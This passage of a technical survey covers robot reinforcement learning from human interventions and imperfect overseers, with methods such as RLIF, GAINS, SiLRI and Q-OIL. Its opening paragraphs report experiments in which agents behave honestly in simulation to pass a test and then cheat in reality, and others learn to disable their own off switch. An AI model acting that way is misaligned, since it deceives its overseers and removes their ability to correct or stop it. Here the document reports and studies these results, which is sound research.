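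Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose reality, tried to cheat and were caught. Empirical SARSA agents chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and cheated there. Policy search found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves honestly in simulation, passes the test and then cheats in reality. Each method produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they leave the flaw in the reward visible to the supervisor.

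Ignoring changes to an agent's actions can also lead it to learn a worse policy. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it because their updates ignored the later loss of control. Those trained with empirical SARSA and policy search avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they learned to disable their own off switch.

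### Doing better than the overseer

An agent that receives a reward can compare the results of different actions and improve on the overseer. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). The overseer in the paper is a program, called the reference policy.

In LOLS, the agent follows its own policy to some state and tries each available action there. After each action, either the agent or the reference policy, picked at random, finishes the run, and LOLS records the final loss. The agent then learns to prefer the actions with the lowest loss. If the reference always finished the run, an action leading to a state the reference handles badly would get a high loss, even if the agent could have handled that state well. If the agent always finished it, the agent would get no help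 from the reference.

Chang and colleagues prove a bound on a weighted sum of the agent's loss compared with the reference and its loss compared with the best single-step changes to its own policy. The bound holds however good or bad the reference is. Apart from a learning error that does not always vanish, the agent either matches the reference and has little to gain from changing any one decision, or already performs substantially better than the reference.

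They tested this on parsing, where a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence in a series of decisions. The bad reference chose arbitrary legal actions. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct parent word, with the agent choosing the path to each test state:

| Quality of the reference | Reference finishes | Random mix (LOLS) | Agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
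| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Replacing the optimal reference with the bad one lowered the mix's score by only 1.1 points, compared with 14.9 points when relying on the reference alone. With an optimal reference, the mix scored no better than letting the reference finish.

This method suits parsing because a program can return to the same half-read sentence repeatedly and try different actions, whereas a robot that has jammed a memory card cannot rewind and try the others. Chang and colleagues also give a version that tries one random action per run, which makes the estimates noisier. They show that improvement can be slow by constructing tasks in which any method that changes one decision at a time may reach a policy that no single change can improve only after a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length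 of the task. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM (2023)* adapts LOLS to language models and replaces the random mix with two stages. The model first learns with the reference's help, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several imperfect overseers can be more useful than one if the agent knows which one to follow in each situation. Suppose one operator succeeds 90% of the time from the left side of a table and 20% from the right, and a second operator has the opposite rates. If half the runs start on each side, each operator succeeds 55% of the time. An agent that matched the better operator on each side would succeed 90% of the time.

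Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, make this the standard the agent has to meet. If V_k(s) is the value of letting overseer k finish from state s, the baseline is the highest of these values in each state. The agent looks one step ahead and chooses the action that maximises

reward + expected value of max_k V_k(s′)

With exact values, this policy is at least as good as every overseer in every state, but in practice the agent has to estimate those values. In the MAMBA algorithm, the agent acts up to a random moment, and then a randomly chosen overseer finishes the run. The rewards after the switch train the value estimate for that overseer. The agent never needs to see the overseers' actions, but errors in the value estimates can mislead it. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the agent relies on these estimates, where 0 is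 one-step improvement on the overseers and 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In four simulated control tasks with partly trained programs as overseers, MAMBA outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitated only the best overseer. Adding overseers that were weaker overall could speed up learning, since they may still be better in some states. The benefit shrank in the more complex tasks, where the agent had to estimate more value functions from the same number of runs.

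*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement (2023)* identifies two weaknesses in MAMBA. Choosing overseers at random wastes many runs on poor ones, and if all the overseers are poor, the baseline is poor too. The paper's algorithm chooses overseers more actively and adds the agent's current policy to the set, so that the agent can build on its own progress where no overseer is good.

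LOLS and MAMBA both need a reward that is unaffected by the overseer's mistakes. Chang and colleagues scored their parser against sentences with known structures, and Cheng and colleagues took rewards from a simulator. If the operator who presses a memory card in at an angle also marks the result as a success, the critic learns to assign a high value to the mistake, and reinforcement learning reproduces it just as imitation would.

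## Treating an intervention as a sign of failure

An agent with no trustworthy reward can still learn from the overseer's decision to intervene. People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it. *RLIF*, short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", therefore penalizes the agent for each intervention and does not train the policy to copy the correction.

### From takeover to penalty

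If the overseer takes control at step t, the program gives the agent's step t − 1 a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. All the steps go into one dataset, which can start with some demonstrations. The critic and the policy train on the whole dataset before the next round begins.

The dataset mixes the overseer's actions with those of many earlier versions of the agent, so RLIF needs an off-policy algorithm. It uses an existing one, RLPD, which makes many updates for each recorded step and trains several critics. With these rewards, the critics estimate discounted future penalties. If the discount is 0.99, an action that leads straight to a takeover has a value of −1, one that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, and one that never leads to a takeover has a value of 0. A clumsy correction does little harm unless it leaves the agent in a state where it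 soon needs help again.

This works only if the timing of interventions carries information. The paper assumes the following gate:

P(intervention) = β if Q_ref(s, correction) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

P(intervention) = 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref is the overseer's judgement of how good each action is, δ is the shortfall the overseer tolerates, and β is how reliably the overseer acts on that judgement. The overseer can be much better at judging actions than at correcting them. With β = 0.95, the value in most of the experiments, the agent receives a penalty for 95% of bad actions and 5% of acceptable ones. Random misses and needless interventions do not change which action looks better as long as β is above 0.5, but the agent needs more data as β approaches 0.5.

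Treating an intervention as a sign of failure fits real overseers poorly. Those studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues reacted to stalled progress rather than to single bad actions. Their fitted takeover rates were 0.599 after a stall and 0.377 otherwise. Telling these two rates apart takes roughly 80 times as many observations as telling 0.95 from 0.05.

### The bound on the loss

The paper limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

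loss ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_ref is the value of the reference policy, which the overseer's judgement favours, and V_exp is the value of the overseer's own actions. The discount is γ, and ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy disagrees with the reference policy and with the overseer's actions. The matching bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with V\* − V_exp. For example, if V\* = 80, V_ref = 75, V_exp = 65, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the loss is at most 7 for RLIF and 17 for DAgger.

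The comparison shows that RLIF has the stronger guarantee, but it does not show that RLIF learns the better policy on every task. The proof also assumes that the overseer steps in whenever the agent's action falls more than δ short of the reference policy's action, and that the overseer's own actions never fall short by more than δ. In the example, the overseer can therefore be at most δ/(1 − γ) = 10 worse than the reference. The simulated overseers in the experiments followed a looser rule that compared the agent's action with their own correction. Under that rule, a weak overseer can let poor actions pass because its own corrections are poor, so the theorem does not directly explain the experimental results.

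### Poor corrections with good timing

The simulated tasks were turning a pen in a robot hand and making two robots with legs, a walker and a hopper, move forward. The overseers were programs of varying skill. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of a reference expert.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, timing from Q_ref | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
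| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

All the methods started from 10 to 50 recorded expert runs. Plain imitation of these runs scored 54.1 on the pen, 44.5 on the walker and 64.8 on the hopper. With the weakest overseers, HG-DAgger scored lower than plain imitation on every task, so using their bad corrections was worse than using none.

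RLIF did well with overseers who steered badly because they still chose good moments to intervene. It did much worse when both their steering and their timing were poor. When the weak walker overseer used a Q_ref trained on data from an expert scoring 10%, RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 33.6. With the strong overseer, the same change lowered it from 109.0 to 78.9.

In the real-world test, a person supervised a robot arm fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm saw only camera images and acted ten times a second. Touching a 3D mouse gave the person control and penalised the arm's last step before the takeover. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm reached 100% success in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets. It reached 95% in seven rounds on a second task, unfolding a cloth. Both rates come from 20 trials.

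### When the takeover comes late

Suppose a robot acts 30 times a second and makes a mistake at frame 0. If the overseer takes over at frame 1, the penalty of −1 falls on the mistake. If the overseer takes over ten frames (a third of a second) later, at frame 11, the penalty falls on frame 10. In this delayed case, with a discount factor of 0.99, the critic eventually values the mistake at −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90.

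Most of the penalty therefore reaches the mistake. If a better action at frame 0 would have avoided the takeover, the critic can learn to value that action at 0 and the mistake at −0.90. But the penalty reaches frame 0 through ten successive estimates, each with its own error, and it weakens as the lag grows. At the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds found among drivers, the mistake is about 82 frames back and has a value of −0.44. With a discount of 0.97, the mistake's value is −0.74 at a lag of ten frames and −0.08 at 82.

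The larger problem is that correct actions are penalized when they come just before a takeover. Suppose the robot has noticed its error and is steering back correctly by frame 10, but the overseer has already decided to act, which the robot's cameras do not show. If half the robot's visits to this state follow a recent mistake and end in a takeover, the critic values the recovery action at about −0.5. The takeover would have happened whatever the robot did at frame 10, but if the robot has tried only the recovery there, untried actions now look better.

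If the agent also receives a reward for success, a rescue can raise the estimated value of the mistake that led to it. Suppose the overseer takes over and the run succeeds 50 steps after the mistake, for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward adds about 6.05 to the mistake's value, far more than the 0.90 the penalty subtracts. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by assigning the outcome only to the steps the agent takes after the intervention.

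### Moving the blame back to the mistake

The idea of modelling the overseer's delay is older than RLIF. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future feedback, because it assumes the person has already considered an action's long-term effects.

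TAMER divides the credit from each key press among the preceding steps. Each step's share is the probability that the person was reacting to it, calculated from an assumed distribution of human delay. In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, acting about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the last four steps before a key press receive 0%, 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the credit, starting with the most recent. If the person gives no feedback, TAMER makes no update, since they may have stopped paying attention.

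Nineteen people trained the car. In its first five attempts, it did better on average than two versions of a standard reinforcement-learning program, but one of those versions then caught up. The test did not compare different delay distributions, so it does not show how accurate the assumed distribution has to be.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, varied the delay in feedback. Their simulated overseer responded after 0, 1 or 2 steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely. In a maze, adding the feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback was prompt but not when it was delayed. DQN-TAMER trains one network on the task reward and another on the feedback, then chooses actions by a weighted sum of their outputs, with the weight on the feedback shrinking over time. This method handled delayed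 and infrequent feedback best, and it kept improving after the feedback stopped. However, this was a mild test of a wrong delay model, because the learner assumed the correct range of delays and was wrong only about their probabilities.

Robot systems apply similar ideas to takeovers. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalises the three steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. It does this only for the first two interventions in a run, so that the penalties do not outweigh the success reward of 10. On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while a version without the penalties reached 92% and had not converged after 30 minutes. The comparison shows that the penalties help, but not whether spreading them over three steps helps, because no version penalised only the last step. At seven actions a second, the three steps cover 0.43 seconds,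 so the penalties would miss the mistake if the overseer took longer than that to react.

Another approach looks for the mistake in the recording. The PACT method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. In runs that succeeded after a takeover, it finds where estimated progress began to fall and marks the steps from there until progress recovers or the overseer steps in. PACT then lowers the critic's targets for those steps, most strongly near the end of the stretch. The size of the reduction is

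max(Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, correction), 0)

where s is the state at the takeover. On five real-robot tasks, PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% compared with Luo and colleagues' method, and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. Part of the gain may come from another component, which trains the policy directly towards the corrections.

The formula assumes that the human's correction is better than the agent's action, so PACT treats the critic as wrong whenever the critic's estimates imply otherwise. In the user study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of cases. PACT could therefore often lower an estimate that was right.

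### Silence is not approval

RLIF gives 0, the highest reward, to every step that does not trigger a takeover. If the overseer overlooks a failure at random, later penalties outweigh the missed one. But a failure the overseer cannot see, for instance because the gripper hides the slot, goes unpenalized, so the agent learns that it is as good as success.

The absence of a takeover is an even less reliable sign of good behaviour when overseers react late, because they also don't intervene in the steps between the mistake and the takeover. In a simulated highway test with human overseers, Zhu and colleagues tried Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method that treats states shortly before a takeover as bad and other states without one as good. Cars trained with EIL drove fastest but crashed or left the road in every run. Those trained with HG-DAgger, which doesn't use the absence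 of a takeover as a signal, did so in 85% of runs. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad also worked poorly, presumably because many of them were harmless.

In Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, the overseer afterwards rates how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from "a minor mistake" to "already crashed". The method then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant overseer step in must be worse than one that an equally or less tolerant overseer let pass. No such conclusion follows when a less attentive overseer doesn't step in. The policy learns to avoid costly actions and to imitate the corrections.

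This lowered the failure rate on the highway to 34%. The rate rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the overseers' answers with the tolerance level they had requested in advance. Much of the benefit therefore came from accurate answers. The gains were smaller on two other roads. The failure rate was 24% at a roundabout, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and 40% at an intersection, compared with 45%. *MILE* also models why the overseer chose not to intervene.

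Even an overseer who catches every failure may not convey what the task is. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose overseer stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the lander learned to avoid the ground altogether. The paper proves that RLIF's objective rates all behaviours that avoid all interventions equally. Its method, RIFT, reduces interventions while keeping the agent close to a starting policy, which resolves the ambiguity if that policy already contains some information about the task.

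Needless interventions can have a similar effect. If an operator is nervous near the slot and interrupts 40% of good attempts there but only 5% elsewhere, the agent has an incentive to avoid the slot. The errors are random on each visit, but their higher rate near the slot is systematic and does not average out.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

In a video-marking study, Zhang and colleagues found large variation in when people would intervene, and they designed GAINS to handle this inconsistent timing. The same action may lead to success on one occasion and a takeover on another, so the critic in GAINS predicts the distribution of returns rather than only the average, as an ordinary critic does.

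GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover or for a safety violation. The success reward is important. With RLIF's original reward, an agent learning to open a simulated cabinet did as well for about 3,000 training steps and then got rapidly worse, because it had learned mainly to avoid interventions.

Two critics each predict 25 quantiles of the return, from the worst outcomes to the best. To compute a training target, GAINS takes the 50 predictions for the next state, drops the two highest, multiplies the rest by the discount and adds the reward. Dropping the two highest counters the critics' tendency to overestimate. When the robot acts, the policy proposes several actions, and GAINS averages the lowest 50% or 70% of the predicted outcomes for each, depending on the task. The robot then takes the action with the highest average.

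Suppose action A has ten equally likely outcomes, eight worth 9 and two worth 3, while action B is always worth 7. A has the higher mean, 7.8, but the worst half of its outcomes averages 6.6, so GAINS chooses B. This caution is sensible if A's low outcomes are near-collisions, but if they come from an overseer who interrupts good attempts one time in five, GAINS gives up the better action. The critic learns the same distribution in both cases, so pessimism can worsen the effect of needless interventions.

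Zhang and colleagues' simulated benchmark has four tasks. On the longest, arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than Luo and colleagues' method. In this benchmark, RLIF also received the success reward and safety penalties. GAINS also led on straightening a rope. On the easier tasks, lifting a cube and opening a cabinet, a method that partly imitates the corrections did about as well as GAINS. It also learned faster than the other baselines, probably because the corrections came from trained programs and were reliable. After deliberate disturbances, such as random noise in the robot's movements, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average.

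On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate within 35 to 60 minutes and completed the tasks faster than the human demonstrations did. RLIF did poorly at inserting the plug, which the researchers attribute to late or inaccurate interventions when the view was blocked. The success rates are calculated over the last ten training episodes and averaged across three training runs.

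Zhang and colleagues also tested GAINS on the box task with parts of it removed. Without pessimistic action choice, success fell by 13.4 points and each training run had 28 more safety violations on average. Replacing the distribution with a single average also clearly lowered success. The largest reported drop, 30.7 points, came from removing a change to the critic's loss function that gives large errors near a success more influence. Much of GAINS's advantage therefore comes from learning faster from success rather than from handling takeovers better. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the overseer's delay, so their results do not show how much delay GAINS can tolerate.

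### Correcting or smoothing

A method can correct a late signal only if it has evidence of when the mistake happened, and the takeover alone does not provide that evidence. TAMER assumes a delay, Zhu and colleagues ask the overseer, and PACT looks for a fall in progress. RLIF and GAINS have no such evidence and rely on averaging over many runs.

| Timing error | Effect on RLIF and GAINS | What could correct it |
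|---|---|---|
| Late by a varying amount | Smoothed: nearby steps share the blame | An accurate delay model, the overseer's own report, or a progress estimate |
| Random misses and needless takeovers, equally common everywhere | Averages out in RLIF; pessimism in GAINS can still favour a worse action | More data, with a critic that uses the mean |
| Failures the overseer always misses in the same state | RLIF learns that they are acceptable; GAINS can still learn from the missing success reward | A task reward that registers the failure |
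| Needless takeovers concentrated in certain states | The agent avoids those states unless the success reward outweighs the penalty | Evidence that the interrupted action would have worked |

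## Learning from corrections that are not equally reliable

RLIF and GAINS learn mainly from when people intervene. The corrections themselves are also informative, but some are better than anything the robot would have done and others are worse than not intervening. A method that uses them must determine how closely to follow each one.

### Leaving the judgement to the critic

In HIL-SERL, the system built by Luo and colleagues, this decision falls to the critic. For each recorded state s, the update changes the policy so as to increase

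average of Q(s, a), with a drawn from the policy

plus a small reward for keeping the actions varied. The overseer's action does not appear in this formula, so a correction can affect the policy only by changing the critic's estimates. Once the critic has given a poor correction a low value, nothing else in the formula pulls the policy back towards it.

The same formula makes learning from good corrections slow. In the critic's training data, a good correction is one more step with a reward of 0, and its only benefit is a slightly earlier success. With a discount of 0.99, an action that leaves 40 steps to go is worth 0.669, and one that leaves 42 is worth 0.656. The policy won't learn to favor the better action until the critic's estimates are accurate enough to separate these values. Storing corrections in both buffers trains the critic on them more often, but the policy update still treats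 them like any other data.

The critic also has to learn that the alternatives are worse, which requires the robot to try them. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* points out that HIL-SERL therefore needs a lot of the robot's own experience, especially in a large workspace. In that paper's tests, objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. HIL-SERL did not learn to hang a decorative knot on a hook in this setup in 65 minutes of training.

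*ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic around the human's actions. More commonly, methods add imitation to the policy's training and vary the strength of the imitation with how reliable each correction is.

### Following people where they agree

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (December 2025) presents SiLRI, a method that estimates how reliable human corrections are from how consistently people act. In 20 demonstrations of the knot task, people moved similarly when they picked up the knot, but their movements varied where the task required precision. SiLRI treats such variation as a sign that people are unsure what to do, and relies more on reinforcement learning in those states.

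A network estimates the average human action h(s) in each state and the standard deviation σ(s) of human actions, averaged over the directions of movement. It learns from the demonstrations and all the interventions so far, and can also estimate both values in states where no human has acted. It trains only after every 50 new human steps, because constant training on so little data could push σ towards 0 and make the human look more consistent than they are.

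SiLRI then limits how far the policy's action π(s) can be from the human average:

‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1

Each of the six components of an action lies between −1 and 1. The policy can be up to 0.47 away from the human average if σ is 0.02, and up to 1.38 away if σ is 0.3.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit. It is a weight, λ(s), that a further network learns for each state. The policy trains to minimise

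[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

λ rises while the policy is outside the limit, which gives imitation more weight, and falls towards 0 once the policy is inside, so that the critic has most of the weight. Imitation has 75% of the total weight when λ = 3 and 23% when λ = 0.3. The multiplier's network learns 100 times more slowly than the others, because λ has no upper bound and can otherwise grow large enough to destabilise training. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, so training shifted from imitation to reinforcement learning without a preset schedule.

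The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. Besides HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, they compared it with ConRFT, which combines reinforcement learning with an imitation term of fixed weight. The table shows success rates without human help, over 15 trials per task, on the four tasks that also had a robustness test.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
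| Close a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 53% | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| Hang the knot | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 87% |
| Average | 72% | 42% | 59% | 89% |
| Average when someone moved the object mid-task | 22% | 20% | 34% | 68% |

SiLRI also learned faster than the other reinforcement-learning methods. After 15 minutes of training, it opened the cabinet about 90% of the time. ConRFT took about 10 minutes longer to reach that level, and HIL-SERL about 20 minutes longer. HG-DAgger was generally ahead for the first 10 minutes of training, but on the knot task its success rate later fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated.

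Without the imitation term, the robot learned the bin task just as well but took about 13 minutes longer. With a fixed λ of 0.5, it learned quickly at first and then got worse as more poor corrections came in. Reducing imitation in time therefore protects the final result.

SiLRI was also less sensitive than HG-DAgger to the operator's skill. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training on the T-shaped block, SiLRI's success rate across one skilled and one unskilled operator stayed around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. Two operators are too few to measure the variation between operators well.

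All these operators had a written procedure for when to intervene. They were to complete the task themselves in the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot deviated seriously, they were to let it run to the time limit, stepping in earlier only if it made the same deviation twice. The researchers admit that nobody can follow this strictly, but they found that the timing of interventions strongly affected the results, particularly for HIL-SERL and ConRFT. The operators also corrected the success classifier whenever it was wrong, so the reward was more reliable than it would have been with an unattended classifier.

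### When people agree on a wrong action

Consistency is a poor guide to quality if people make the same mistake every time. Suppose the best movement along one axis is +0.5, but a misleading camera angle makes operators push to about −0.5, with σ = 0.02, while their other movements are right. The squared distance between the best action and the human average is 1, above the limit of 0.22. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the policy is outside the limit, until it outweighs even a perfect critic. The policy therefore ends up at about −0.03, roughly halfway between the human average and the best action.

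If the same operators were less consistent, with σ = 0.3, the limit would be 1.9 and the policy could reach +0.5. So when two groups of operators are equally wrong on average, the more consistent group can do more harm.

An experiment in *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. A robot had to pick up a sandbag and put it down elsewhere. Normally, the operator's interventions brought the robot back near the desired path. In a second version, every intervention instead moved it away from unsafe regions, which kept it safe but did not advance the task. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%. SiLRI therefore does worse when interventions only keep the robot safe, but Mo and colleagues did not report how consistent the corrections were, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to their consistency.

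Their own method, OHP-RL, fell only from 68% to 52%. It treats each intervention as a preference between two actions, the human's and the one the policy had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one, with a weight that depends on the state. In states with interventions, the target for this weight is

1 / (1 + e^−A), where A = Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)

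The target is 0 in states where the robot acted by itself. OHP-RL can react to a consistent mistake, because a low value for the human's action reduces the weight, but the reduction is small. With a success reward of 1, the values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target ranges only from about 0.27 for a disastrous correction to about 0.73 for an excellent one.

A test on a bell-pressing task suggests that most of the benefit comes from lowering the weight in states that the robot also reaches by itself, rather than from this judgement of individual corrections. When the target in states with interventions was always 0.5, the robot still succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When the weight was 0.5 in every state, it succeeded 76% of the time. In the main comparison, OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of trials at pushing a ball, compared with 46% for SiLRI and 36% for HIL-SERL.

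### Reliable in one direction, noisy in another

A person guiding a plug into a socket may control its height precisely and its rotation loosely. SiLRI has one σ for the whole action and cannot express this. BEE, by Zhao and colleagues, estimates a separate standard deviation σ_i for each component i of the action. It starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network learns how people correct the movements the VLA proposes, and predicts the corrected action â. BEE then keeps the average of

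(a_i − â_i)² / σ_i²

over all components below a fixed limit. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 1 where σ_i is 0.1, but only 0.11 where σ_i is 0.3. Human corrections of a robot plugging in a phone charger varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one, so the difference is large enough to matter.

BEE averaged 91.2% success across four tasks, compared with 38.8% for the VLA alone and 57.5% for RLT, which builds on the same VLA but does not model how reliable the corrections are. DAgger, which simply imitates the corrections, lowered the VLA's success rate at plugging in the charger from 90% to 63.3%.

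Zhao and colleagues also tried SiLRI and HIL-SERL on two of the tasks. Neither method succeeded, and the operator was in control for more than 90% of the training. This comparison is weak evidence about BEE's constraint, because the two methods had to learn their policies from scratch with the same small amount of robot data. In a fairer test, the researchers replaced BEE's constraint with a single limit per state and left everything else unchanged. The success rate on the charger did not change, as the robot was already near its maximum there, but success at hanging up a snack packet dropped sharply. BEE still measures reliability by consistency, so it applies its tightest constraint to mistakes that people always make in the same direction.

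### Rewarding the overseer's steps

Q-OIL (November 2026), by Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives a small bonus to every step the overseer controls, without estimating how reliable the corrections are. The bonus leads the agent to try what the overseer did, and the agent then learns from the task reward whether it was good. They chose this design because corrections in their user study were often poor but usually better than the robot's own action.

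The bonus could easily backfire. If takeovers earn a bonus, the actions that cause takeovers look better too, because their value includes the value of the states they lead to. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. Each trains towards a target:

task critic: reward + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′. The bonus is a constant b if the overseer acted at this step, and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the optimistic critic, but both targets use the task critic's estimate of future value, which never includes a bonus.

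A three-state example shows the effect. From the start, a robot can move directly to an aligned position or drift until it gets stuck. If it gets stuck, the overseer takes over and moves it to the aligned position in one step. The next action from there succeeds and earns a reward of 1. Suppose the discount is 0.99, b is 0.025 (as in Q-OIL's simulations), and the policy has just learned to copy the correction.

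| Action | True value | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: move to the aligned position | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Start: drift until stuck | 0.980 | 1.005 | 0.980 |
| Stuck: the overseer's correction | 0.990 | 1.015 | 1.015 |

With one critic, drifting looks better than moving directly, so the robot learns to get stuck. Any bonus above 0.01 has this effect here. With two critics, the correction still earns its bonus without rewarding the mistake that led to it. Real takeovers last longer, which makes the problem worse for a single critic. A takeover of 20 steps would add about 0.46 in bonuses, almost half the reward for success.

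In simulation, the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Q-OIL's success rate barely changed, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. In a small grid navigation task, the single critic spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before it reached the goal.

The size of the bonus also determines how bad a correction can be and still be favoured. With b = 0.025, the optimistic critic favours a correction that wastes up to two steps when success is close, or up to three when it is 40 steps away. Once the task critic is accurate, a correction that wastes more steps is no longer favoured, whether the mistake is random or systematic, because the task critic estimates the correction's value from its results.

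### Why the bonus fades

In Q-OIL, the average bonus shrinks without a schedule, because people intervene less as the robot improves and a growing share of the recorded steps carries no bonus. The average bonus for each action shrinks in the same way. If the record contains ten steps in which the overseer made a certain correction and 30 in which the robot made the same movement by itself, the average bonus for that movement is a quarter of b. If the share of human steps in the record falls to 0, the two critics agree and the policy trains on the task reward alone.

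The bonus disappears only if the overseer stops intervening. Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress-based simulated overseer often takes over even when the robot is making good progress, so with this overseer the bonus can shrink but not disappear. Q-OIL also includes an imitation term for the corrections, which made learning faster and steadier on the longer of two tasks in a test with people. The term's weight stays fixed at about 0.1, so a consistently wrong correction still weakly influences the policy after the bonus has faded.

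### How well Q-OIL works

The researchers compared Q-OIL with six other methods: HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, RLIF, SIRIUS, PVP and BC+RL. SIRIUS imitates both the robot's steps and the human's, with different weights. PVP trains the critic to prefer human actions. BC+RL combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, and it is the most informative comparison because Q-OIL with a bonus of 0 is exactly BC+RL.

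On three simulated object-handling tasks with the progress-based overseer, Q-OIL learned faster and reached higher success rates than the other methods. Its performance dropped when the simulated overseers were less skilled, but by less than that of the other methods. Its lead was largest with the weakest overseers, which succeeded only 42% to 58% of the time on their own.

When four people supervised runs to rank the algorithms, Q-OIL reached the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. Each method had only 8,000 steps to learn to lift a cube and 12,000 to learn to move a can, so the result is about learning speed. HIL-SERL failed to learn in this time but might have caught up with more steps.

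One person supervised a real Franka arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. It also completed an average of 90% more tasks in the same number of steps. Each evaluation had only 10 to 20 attempts.

The last test used a two-armed robot with a pretrained VLA. The VLA stayed fixed, and Q-OIL learned small adjustments to its movements.

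| | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket: success | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube: success | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on the backpack task is too large to be due to chance in the evaluation, but the difference on the pouring task could be. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. On the backpack task, both methods learned to pick up the bottle, but only Q-OIL learned to stretch the pocket open and insert it. The researchers suggest that the bonus led the robot to keep exploring around the corrections at this step, which was the hardest.

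### Learning from the best recoveries

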